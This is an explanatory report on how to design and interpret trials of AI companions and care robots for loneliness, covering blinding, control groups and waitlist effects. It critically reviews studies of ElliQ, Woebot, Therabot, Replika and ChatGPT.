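The disagreement is partly due to imprecise estimates. Most of MetaBLIND's evidence on raters comes from yes-or-no outcomes. Trials of companions mostly use rating scales, and for these MetaBLIND's interval is wide enough to include much of the range that Hróbjartsson's team found.

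The estimated effect of blinding raters also depends on how trials are compared. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, found almost no effect when it pooled comparisons between different trials (a ratio of 1.01). When a blinded and an unblinded rater made subjective yes-or-no judgements within the same trials, the ratio was 0.64. Trials that blind their raters differ from trials that don't in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often test treatments under everyday conditions, where the benefits are smaller, and this could cancel out an exaggeration. Some trials may also have been misclassified because their reports were unclear or raters found out who had received what. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results agree.

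Comparing blinded and unblinded raters within a trial avoids most of these problems, but few trials use both, and those that do may not be typical. The two raters may also follow different procedures, as when one sees a face and the other a photograph. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found an exaggeration of only 0.09, with an interval that included zero, in the six trials where both raters used the same procedure. In the ten where the procedures differed, it was 0.30. Some of the overall 0.23 may therefore have come from differences in procedure rather than from the lack of blinding.

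The same data allow a weak test of commercial influence. Unblinded raters exaggerated effects by 0.28 in the ten industry-funded trials and by 0.13 in the other six. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

There is less evidence on how users' knowledge of what they received affects results, though this matters more for chatbots. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same study. In trials of complementary and alternative medicine, a lack of blinding exaggerated the benefits patients reported by 0.56 standard deviations. In dentistry, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (2018) found effects 0.19 larger in trials that did not blind both patients and raters.

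None of this evidence is specific to companions. About two-thirds of the MetaBLIND trials tested drugs, and only one of its 18 meta-analyses of patients' own ratings concerned a psychological, behavioural or educational treatment. Moustgaard's team were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding wherever feasible. An effect of 0.2 from raters who know which treatment each participant received seems to be weak evidence by itself, while an effect of 0.8 would be hard to explain by observer bias alone.

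### Remedies when everyone can see the robot

Researchers can usually blind the raters even when they can't blind anyone else, but often don't. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials that four major medical journals published in 2010. Of the 152 that were at least partly unblinded, 125 needed someone to assess the main outcome, and few of those used a blinded assessor.

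In a care home, the raters could work from film as follows:

1. Film residents in every group at the same times of day, when no robot is in the room.
2. Cut out anything that reveals the group, such as a seal on a shelf or a remark about it, and give each clip a random number.
3. Mix the clips from all groups and all weeks, so that every rater scores some of each.
4. Have a second rater score a sample of clips from every group, to check that the raters share one standard.

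This would avoid both problems with the coding in the PARO trial, but it would measure only benefits that outlast the session. To measure a resident's pleasure while holding the seal, researchers could crop the film to the face and remove the sound. A rater might still guess the treatment from where the resident was looking, but would have far fewer clues.

Outside interviewers are suitable for participants who can answer questions. They should work away from the care home, with no access to files that show who received what. O’Keeffe gives the example of a waiting-list trial in which interviewers and therapists share a building, so an interviewer could learn someone's group by seeing them arrive for a session. Interviewers can ask participants not to mention their treatment and remind them at each visit. Someone else should ask any questions that only make sense for one group, such as how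 often a person uses the robot. If a participant reveals their group, a new interviewer can take over, or a blinded rater can score an edited recording of the interview. Of the 27 trials that explained how they kept assessors blind, 11 described only one method.

Sensors and medication records don't depend on a rater's opinion, but staff can still influence them. Besides the armbands, the PARO trial planned an audit of as-needed psychotropic drugs, starting five weeks before the sessions, according to its ANZCTR entry. As-needed drug use is a useful measure because it shows what staff did. But a care worker who believes the seal calms people may try it before giving a sedative, so a fall in drug use could reflect that belief. Regular prescriptions would be less vulnerable if the doctor didn't know which group the patient was in.

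Expectations are worth measuring before treatment starts. As soon as participants learn their group, researchers can ask them and the care staff how much benefit they expect. If expectations are the same in both groups, they are an unlikely explanation for a later difference. If they differ, researchers can check whether the most hopeful people improved most, but according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis reliably corrects for this kind of bias once it is there. It is therefore better to ask the question in a pilot study, while the team can still change how it describes the two conditions.

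Asking raters to guess who received what is a popular check on blinding, but the answers are hard to interpret because raters can base their guesses on who improved. Suppose that 60% of people with a companion improve and 30% of the comparison group do. A rater who knows nothing about the groups but guesses "companion" for everyone who improved, and "comparison" for everyone else, will be right about 60% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the groups are the same size, that is 65% overall, well above the 50% expected from chance. O'Keeffe suggests relying on raters' own reports of whether they found out. Researchers who still want guesses could collect them early, before there is much improvement to see, and ask for the reason behind each one.

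Pitre and colleagues recommend studies within a trial, which test a research method inside an ongoing trial. In a trial of a care-home robot, staff and outside raters could score the same residents on the same scale. The difference between their scores would directly measure observer bias for robots, so researchers would no longer have to rely on estimates from trials of wrinkle fillers and drugs.

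## What should the comparison group receive?

Even with perfectly blinded raters, a trial can only measure the difference between two groups, and that difference depends on what the comparison group receives. Researchers can give that group nothing, the company of another person, or something in between.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that people who use a chatbot for a month become 5.0 points less lonely on some scale. Natural change accounts for 2.0 of those points, attention for 1.5, expectation for 0.5, novelty for 0.7, and a lasting effect specific to the chatbot for 0.3. Researchers running a real trial could not see this breakdown and would see only one of the numbers in the last column.

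| What the comparison group receives | What the comparison removes | Question it answers | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison group | Nothing | Did users improve? | 5.0 |
| Waitlist | Natural change, if waiting does not alter it | Is it better to have the chatbot now than to wait for it? | 3.0 or more |
| Usual care | Natural change | Is the chatbot worth adding to what people already get? | 3.0 |
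| Familiar activity with equal time and expectations | Attention and expectation as well | Is the chatbot better than another pastime? | 1.0 |
| Equally new activity with equal time and expectations | Novelty as well | Does the chatbot do anything that other new activities don't? | 0.3 |
| Same chatbot with its key feature disabled | Everything the two versions share | Does that feature help? | 0.3 or less |
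| A person | Whatever a person also provides | Is the chatbot as good as human company? | Possibly negative |

People in usual care improve by 2.0 points through natural change, so the chatbot's advantage over usual care is 3.0 points. If the comparison group instead spends the same amount of time writing a diary, and the researchers describe the diary as just as promising, the group improves by 4.0 points (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) and the chatbot's advantage falls to 1.0. If the diary is also as new to them as the chatbot is to its users, they improve by 4.7 points and the advantage falls to 0.3.

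None of these figures is wrong. A council that would otherwise offer lonely residents nothing may reasonably care about the 3.0, but a company that says its chatbot's conversation relieves loneliness needs to show the 0.3. Using the 3.0 to support the company's claim causes confusion.

### Matching a chatbot, and matching a person

A well-matched control is harder to find for a chatbot than for a weekly visit. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for reviewing the comparison groups in this field. Druart and colleagues argue that a control may need to match a chatbot's notifications, appearance and back-and-forth conversation, as well as the time people spend on it. Researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a little educational material. *The use of chatbots as interventions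 for mental health conditions* lists the controls in an earlier review of 32 chatbot trials: 13 were passive, 9 were active, 8 gave people information, and only one matched attention.

The closest match is the same product with one feature disabled, as in the trial that compared PARO with a switched-off seal, but this comparison tests only that feature. Suppose the chatbot's lasting benefit is 0.3 points, with 0.2 from responding to what the user writes and 0.1 from remembering earlier conversations. A trial that switched off the memory would find a benefit of 0.1 points, which would underestimate the chatbot's whole lasting effect.

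A chatbot can be less effective than a person and still help. If regular phone calls from a volunteer reduced loneliness by 6.0 points, the chatbot would do 1.0 point worse than the calls but still 3.0 points better than usual care. A chatbot may also not help at all. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a study in which first-year students who texted a random fellow student grew less lonely and those who texted a chatbot did not.

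### Do waiting lists hold people back?

A waitlist control group receives nothing during the trial but is promised the treatment afterwards. Researchers like this arrangement because they don't have to refuse anyone help. But someone who expects a companion in a month may put off joining a club or ringing an old friend, and improve less than if they had never heard of the trial.

In the example, suppose waiting cuts natural change from 2.0 points to 1.2. The chatbot's apparent benefit rises from 3.0 to 3.8, although the chatbot works no better. If people on the waitlist became 0.5 points lonelier, the apparent benefit would be 5.5, which is more than the 5.0 points by which chatbot users improved.

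*The Other Side of the Coin*, a paper on psychotherapy, describes two proposed reasons why people on waiting lists may get worse. They expect little from the waiting period, and they may give up their own ways of coping because proper treatment is coming. Harm from negative expectations is called a nocebo effect.

Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, looked for this effect in 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression, with 2,730 participants. They used a network meta-analysis, which can indirectly compare treatments that no trial has compared directly. People who received no treatment were more likely to improve substantially than people on a waiting list, with an odds ratio of 2.9 (interval 1.3 to 5.7). If 16% of a waitlist group improved that much, this ratio implies that about 36% of an untreated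 group would. However, the difference did not hold up after adjustments for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. There were also too few good trials to run the planned checks.

A much larger analysis, *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024), pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. The effect size of therapy was 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. The difference remained after the team adjusted for the kinds of patients and therapies in the trials.

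Patients in therapy improved by about the same amount from their own starting point in both sets of trials, by 1.52 standard deviations with a waitlist control and 1.44 with usual care. Waitlist patients improved by only 0.37, compared with 0.64 for usual-care patients. Most of the extra benefit in waitlist trials therefore comes from the comparison group improving less.

Cuijpers and colleagues think that people on waiting lists wait to change, and they advise researchers to stop using such lists in depression trials. But patients in usual care could also have done better because they got some help, such as a sympathetic doctor or antidepressants, while waitlist patients may have improved as much as anyone does without help. Furukawa's comparison with untreated people is more relevant to this question, though its evidence is weaker.

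The cleanest way to test the effect of being put on a waiting list is to give everyone the same help and tell only some of them that they are waiting. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, did this with 185 heavy drinkers who answered newspaper advertisements in Toronto. Everyone received the same personalised feedback on their drinking, but the researchers told half that it was the treatment and the other half that it was just information to read during a four-week wait.

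Among people who had not yet done much about their drinking, being told they were in treatment or waiting for it made almost no difference. Those who had started cut down from 32.6 to 14.5 drinks a week if they thought they were being treated, but only from 35.5 to 21.4 if they thought they were waiting. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the three planned measures of drinking differed between the groups as a whole and the researchers had not fixed an analysis plan in advance.

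*Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024) repeated the experiment online with 3,388 people. Those who thought they were getting immediate treatment drank about 5% less than those who thought they were waiting, but the interval ran from 17% less to 8% more. Only 954 people answered the follow-up, so the result is less certain than the number of recruits suggests. Waiting lists may therefore do little harm to people who sign up casually on a website and more to people who are about to act. Nobody in these studies was waiting for a companion, but a lonely person who has made the effort to join a trial is probably in the second group.

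### Effect sizes by type of control

Meta-analyses of mental health apps mostly find the same pattern as psychotherapy research. The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* summarises Linardon and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 176 trials. Apps had an effect size of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety, and both effects were larger against inactive controls than against a placebo or usual care. *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety*, which covers 19 trials of apps aimed at both conditions, also found larger effects against a waitlist.

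The results for chatbots are less consistent. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 trials with adolescents and young adults and found an overall effect of 0.35 on distress. The chatbots had no significant advantage over active controls, and the effect in those comparisons was significantly smaller than against passive controls or controls that provided information.

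*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a review of 29 trials with adults, found no significant difference between types of control. The table shows its results beside those for psychotherapy. Positive numbers favour the treatment.

| Treatment and outcome | Weaker control (95% interval) | Stronger control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
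| Psychotherapy, depression | Waitlist: 0.95 (0.85 to 1.04) | Usual care: 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) |
| CBT chatbots, depression | Passive: 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) | Active: 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) |
| CBT chatbots, anxiety | Passive: 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) | Active: 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.39) |

For depression, the chatbots did slightly better against active controls than against passive ones. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of chatbots that compose their own replies and found an average effect of 0.30. The effect was 0.20 larger with passive controls than with active ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

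One reason for the inconsistency is that reviews define "active" differently. Zhang and colleagues count routine care as an active control, and so does *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, a review of self-guided apps in which 58% of studies used only passive controls. Linardon's team, by contrast, found larger effects in comparisons with inactive controls than in comparisons with usual care. A chatbot that outperformed an "active" control may therefore have been compared with a carefully matched activity or only with the care people were already getting.

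Zhang and colleagues also excluded every trial in which the comparison group used a chatbot. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether chatbots work at all, but it removes the studies that could show which part of a chatbot works. The pooled estimate of 0.30 therefore comes entirely from weaker comparisons.

Trials with different controls also differ in other ways, such as how ill their participants are. A single trial that randomised people to a weak control, a strong control or the treatment would avoid this problem, but only three of the 333 trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled included both a waitlist and usual care.

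### ElliQ, Woebot and Therabot

New York's ElliQ programme had no comparison group, so its reported 95% reduction in loneliness corresponds to the 5.0 in the example. The publicity also made the evaluation sound larger than it was. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but Fortune (2023) reported a month later that just over 300 of the planned 834 people had received a robot.

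In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, asks what the figure means but answers with data on how much people use the robot, which does not explain it. According to WAMC, the head of the state's Office for the Aging also called ElliQ cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people. To support that claim, he would need to know how lonely similar people were after receiving the other help.

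Fortune interviewed a woman whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She doubted that she would have got through the following months without the ElliQ robot. She may be right, but her grief might have eased without it. It is easier to credit the robot with the help she got when she fell in her TV room, because ElliQ heard her call out and rang a neighbour and then her daughter. Natural change over time could not have produced those phone calls, although an emergency pendant could also have summoned help.

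The state could have run a fairer test at little extra cost. It was handing out robots gradually, so it could have chosen at random who got one first and surveyed everyone on the same dates. The people still waiting would have formed a waitlist group, which has the drawbacks described above but would still have shown how much loneliness changed without a robot.

In the 2017 trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from CBT, the comparison group received a self-help e-book. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that Woebot reduced depressive symptoms more than the e-book after two weeks, with an effect size of 0.44. An e-book is a better comparison than a waitlist because both groups get something that might help. But an e-book can't hold a conversation, and two weeks is too short for novelty to fade, so part of the effect probably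 comes from attention and newness.

In another trial, Woebot was noninferior after four weeks to a CBT group led by a clinician. Researchers who test for noninferiority decide beforehand how much worse a treatment may be and still count as good enough, then check whether the data rule out a larger shortfall. This is a sensible way to test a cheap substitute, but the result means little if neither treatment did anything, because two groups that improve only through natural change will also look equally good. A third group with no treatment would have shown whether either treatment worked.

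The best-known recent trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waitlist, and prompted the Therabot group daily for four weeks. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports effect sizes between 0.627 and 0.903, which are large for a phone app.

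The waitlist probably inflates these effects. Participants had answered an online advertisement, so many were presumably ready to do something about their problems, and waiting may have held them back, as it seemed to do with the drinkers in Toronto. In the psychotherapy trials that Cuijpers and colleagues analysed, effects were 0.32 larger against a waitlist than against usual care. Subtracting that from Therabot's results would leave roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This is a rough guess, because their analysis excluded treatments without human support. The remainder would also still include the effects of daily attention, high hopes and novelty.

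Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) presents the results more boldly. It says the trial had 106 people, which is presumably the Therabot group without the waitlist. It also reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. That is interesting as a description of how participants felt, but the trial had no group that saw a professional.

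A later trial of a different chatbot used a stricter comparison. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires only. Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group. The therapy chatbot did slightly better than ChatGPT, but the difference was not significant, and neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

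ChatGPT is a much closer match for a therapy chatbot than an e-book or a waitlist is, because it also answers at any hour and in full sentences. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that the therapeutic design mattered, but it doesn't rule out that it did. With about 62 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, and any advantage of the therapy chatbot over ChatGPT could easily be smaller than that.

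### When a weaker comparison is the right one

Strict controls can also mislead. Druart and colleagues warn that a control may contain active ingredients of its own, which would hide a real benefit. Because each type of control suits a different question, they do not rank controls on a single scale of quality.

As with visits from therapy dogs, usual care is the right comparison if the alternative is to offer nothing. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* makes a similar case for trials that test treatments under everyday conditions. Long waits are normal in Britain's National Health Service, so a waitlist can be a realistic comparison there, and an untreated group can be relevant when people would not usually receive care. A housebound widow with no visitors would not otherwise have a matched activity to fill her evenings. If a chatbot makes her 3.0 points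 less lonely, she has little reason to mind that half of the improvement comes from attention.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because novelty accounts for 0.7 of those 3.0 points, and a service that pays for a year of chatbot access after a one-month trial will lose that part of the benefit. In the review of CBT chatbots, the effect on depression was 0.55 at the end of treatment and 0.32 in the smaller set of trials that followed people up later. Usual care also varies. It may include quizzes and outings in a good care home or be nothing at all for someone living alone, so researchers need to record what the comparison group received.

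The service may also have a cheaper option than the chatbot. Suppose keeping a journal has the same lasting effect as the chatbot, 0.3 points, and the two groups have equal attention, expectations and novelty. Both groups improve by 5.0 points, so the difference between them is zero. Lonely people may as well have the journal, if they are equally willing to keep it up. This doesn't mean the chatbot is useless, since both activities beat usual care by 3.0 points. The same goes for a plush toy that comforts a care-home resident as much as a robot does.

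A trial with three groups, one using the product, one doing a matched activity and one receiving usual care, can distinguish a product that doesn't work from a control that works equally well. A two-group trial with a strict control would find no difference between the groups in either case. Moyle's PARO trial used the three-group design.

The main drawback of a stricter comparison group is that it requires a larger trial. If the standard deviation on the loneliness scale is 5 points, the chatbot's 3.0-point advantage over usual care is an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 44 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the 1.0-point advantage over a familiar activity takes about 390 people per group, and detecting the 0.3-point advantage over an equally new activity takes about 4,400. A university team with a small grant can manage the first trial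 and perhaps the second. A company whose chatbot has a million users could recruit for the third without much trouble.

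## Do AI companions reduce loneliness more than other activities do?

Researchers have compared chatbots with YouTube, word games, a one-sentence diary, a fellow student and sitting still for 15 minutes. The six main groups of studies lasted from 15 minutes to five months. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured two different things: how lonely people feel when they finish a conversation, and how lonely they are the rest of the time.

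### Relief and lasting change

Suppose a woman scores 50 on a loneliness scale before she chats with a companion, 44 afterwards, and 50 again the next evening. She gets six points of relief every day, and after a month she is as lonely as when she began. A second user also gets six points of relief from each chat, but she starts every evening 0.2 points better off than the evening before. After a month, her usual score has fallen from 50 to 44. A study that looks only at scores just before and just after each session would report the same benefit for both women. The two quantities need separate definitions:

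**relief = score just before a session − score just after it**

**lasting change = comparison group's score − companion group's score, with both groups measured away from any session**

The value of the relief depends on how long it lasts. A six-point drop lowers the woman's average loneliness over her 16 waking hours by about 0.4 points if it lasts one hour, and by 1.5 points if it lasts a four-hour evening.

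The choice of questionnaire also affects what a trial can detect. Questions about how someone feels right now can detect momentary relief. The full UCLA Loneliness Scale is better at detecting lasting change, because it asks how often 20 statements, such as "I have nobody to talk to", apply to someone, and one pleasant chat shouldn't change those answers much.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

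The claim that a chatbot eases loneliness about as well as a person does comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Before and after, participants answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale.

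| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

All three kinds of conversation reduced loneliness significantly, watching YouTube did not, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The paper concludes that the chatbot did better than YouTube, but it bases this on comparing each group with its own starting point, a method that Bland and Altman warn against. A direct comparison, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, gives the chatbot a 3.7-point advantage over YouTube. The interval runs from about 1 point worse to 8 points better, so the advantage may be real,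 but this experiment does not establish it. Participants also rated how lonely and how connected they felt after the activity. On a combined score where higher means lonelier, chatbot users averaged 34.5 and YouTube viewers 36.8.

Whether the chatbot matched human conversation is just as uncertain. By the same calculation, it did 0.4 points worse than a person, with an interval from about 7 points worse to 6 points better, so it could have been much worse or much better. The chatbot clearly reduced loneliness more than doing nothing did, by 11.7 points. But 4.9 of those points came from the do-nothing group growing lonelier, and that group had to sit for 15 minutes without a phone, a person or a pet.

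The study also excluded about half of its 601 participants because they failed a comprehension question, apparently because it was confusing, though the results were similar when they were included. A bigger problem is that the study kept only the 37% of people in the pretend-human group who believed they had talked to a person, and those people probably had unusually good conversations. The study also moved anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner into the pretend-human group, so assignment was not fully random.

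A later experiment in the same paper is much stronger. In it, 1,381 people each used one of three GPT-4 chatbots for 15 minutes. One was a warm companion called Jessie, another was a general assistant that gave short, formal answers without emotion, and the third would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the third chatbot. In a direct test, Jessie's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations. Since both groups had a capable chatbot for the same length of time, neither novelty nor attention explains much of the gap. This is good evidence that a friendly manner has its own effect on loneliness, at least over 15 minutes.

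Participants' expectations could still explain some of the difference. People who had just answered questions about loneliness and then used a program that would discuss only grammar could easily guess that they had not received the helpful version. Another experiment in the paper left out the first round of questions, which should make the purpose harder to guess, and also found that the companion reduced loneliness.

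De Freitas and colleagues think the companion, Jessie, works mainly by making people feel heard. Participants rated how well the chatbot understood them, giving Jessie 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. These ratings accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than ratings of how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. But participants rated the chatbot and their own loneliness in the same sitting, so someone whose mood had improved for another reason might also have rated the chatbot generously.

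The paper appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. In a *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article by Schoenberger, the marketing professor Hermann calls it the first rigorous causal evidence that AI companions reliably bring "momentary relief from loneliness". None of these single sessions could show more than momentary relief.

### Does daily relief add up?

The same team ran a week-long trial in April 2024. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to the chatbot, which now remembered earlier conversations, and rated their loneliness before and after each session. The other group rated their loneliness once a day and did nothing else. Of the 676 people who completed all seven days, 314 were in the chatbot group.

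Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a drop of 5.9 points (*d* = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six days, so the relief did not steadily wear off. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes a study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They liked it less as time went on and did not come to see it as a friend.

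The chatbot group's scores after a session were also lower than the comparison group's daily scores, by about four points on days 2 and 5. The paper treats this as further evidence that the chatbot helps. The difference does show relief, but the comparison group had no session to be measured after. A test of whether people became less lonely in general would compare the chatbot group's scores from before each session with the comparison group's daily scores.

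Chatbot users seem to have started their sessions about as lonely as people who had no chatbot, which suggests no lasting change. Their loneliness scores before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Loneliness fell during the week in both groups, by an estimated 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring, in which case the questionnaire itself may have helped. These figures are not a formal test, and a week may be too short for relief to accumulate.

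A third group in this trial never used the chatbot, but looked at a screenshot of it and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each imagined session. They predicted a drop of 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9 that real users reported. The paper emphasises that people underestimated the benefit. But this group produced most of the expected pattern of answers without talking to a chatbot, so politeness or expectation could account for much of the drop that users reported. The relief may still be real, since people can also correctly predict real effects, such as being less hungry after lunch.

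### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a comparison, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both activities were solitary, involved typing, rewarded regular use and came with advertisements for a subscription. Participants sent screenshots to prove that they had done the task, which both groups did on an average of 6.6 days a week. They filled in the full UCLA loneliness scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

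Loneliness did not differ significantly between the chatbot and word-game groups, and neither did social health, measured by a questionnaire about belonging, friendships and family. The trial ended with 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The paper reports only that the loneliness difference was not significant, and gives no confidence interval to show how large an effect remains possible.

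The groups did differ on one outcome. On days 7 and 14, chatbot users had a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect. It could be good if the chatbot made people more interested in company, or bad if it left them unsatisfied, but the trial doesn't show which happened.

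The paper focuses more on differences within the chatbot group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But the trial did not assign people to see it as humanlike, so this result is a correlation. The people who saw it as most humanlike also did not score significantly better on the social health questionnaire, so believing that a chatbot has helped one's friendships apparently does not mean that they have improved.

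Four weeks after the trial, 133 participants answered a follow-up survey. By then, 22% of the chatbot group had used Replika again, while 62% of the word-game group had gone back to their games. The survey covered social health and social needs but not loneliness, so it can't show whether loneliness changed later.

### A fellow student, a chatbot and a diary

The clearest test of whether relief turns into lasting change was a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities on the messaging app Discord: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The students filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the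 study and on day 15, so the second score did not come straight after a chat.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among both those who used a chatbot and those who kept a diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The drop among students who texted each other was significantly larger than the drop in the diary group, but the drop in the chatbot group was not. Comparing which results reached significance can mislead, but it matters little here because the chatbot and diary groups had almost the same result. A direct comparison of the students who texted each other with the chatbot group would also show a gap of about seven percentage points.

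Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the diary. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller" because it eased a bad mood without changing how lonely people were.

Comparing the chatbot Sam with a one-sentence diary favours Sam in some ways. Students sent Sam eight to ten messages a day, which takes more time than writing a sentence, and an AI friend is newer and more exciting than a diary. If attention and novelty lowered loneliness scores, they should have fallen much more in the chatbot group than in the diary group. With about 100 students in each group, though, the trial could have missed an advantage of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

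*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two objections to the result. The first is that the student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which Sam could not do. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, makes the same point and suggests that future experiments introduce the pairs online. The meeting may well have helped the students trust each other, so the trial probably overstates how much texting a complete stranger would reduce loneliness. But the meeting does not affect the comparison between Sam and the diary, which shows whether the chatbot reduced loneliness.

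The second objection is that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Hepburn seems to answer this in her interview with Li, where she says that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania built a memory into Sam, so that it could ask about a barbecue someone had mentioned three days before. This doesn't show how well the memory worked. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed.

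A better model might not have helped, though, because Sam was already more supportive than the students. The team had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it scored Sam higher on empathy and engagement than the human partners. This fits poorly with the idea that loneliness falls when people feel heard. Feeling heard may be enough for short-term relief but not for lasting change.

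Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, but the trial did not vary how much support they could give, so Li's explanation remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details, and a student can invite someone to a game night or introduce them to other people. When the team left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the students with a human partner kept chatting, compared with 14% of those with Sam. Only 3% continued the diary.

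This could also explain why a person and a chatbot did equally well in the 15-minute experiment, where the person was an anonymous worker on a website whom the participant would never meet again. A person on the same campus has much more to offer over two weeks, so the students' trial compared the chatbot with the beginning of a human relationship rather than a single conversation.

### When everyone has a chatbot

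*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal), and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

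The latest version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. This null result is fairly informative because each way of talking had about 327 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Whether ChatGPT speaks in an engaging voice or replies in text probably makes little difference to how lonely people are after a month.

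The first version gave a different impression, which much of the news coverage repeated. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness more than text chatbots did, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Researchers assigned the voices at random, but participants chose how much to use them. Comparing heavy voice users with heavy text users therefore means comparing partly self-selected groups, and people who choose to talk to a machine for hours may differ from those who choose to type to it for hours.

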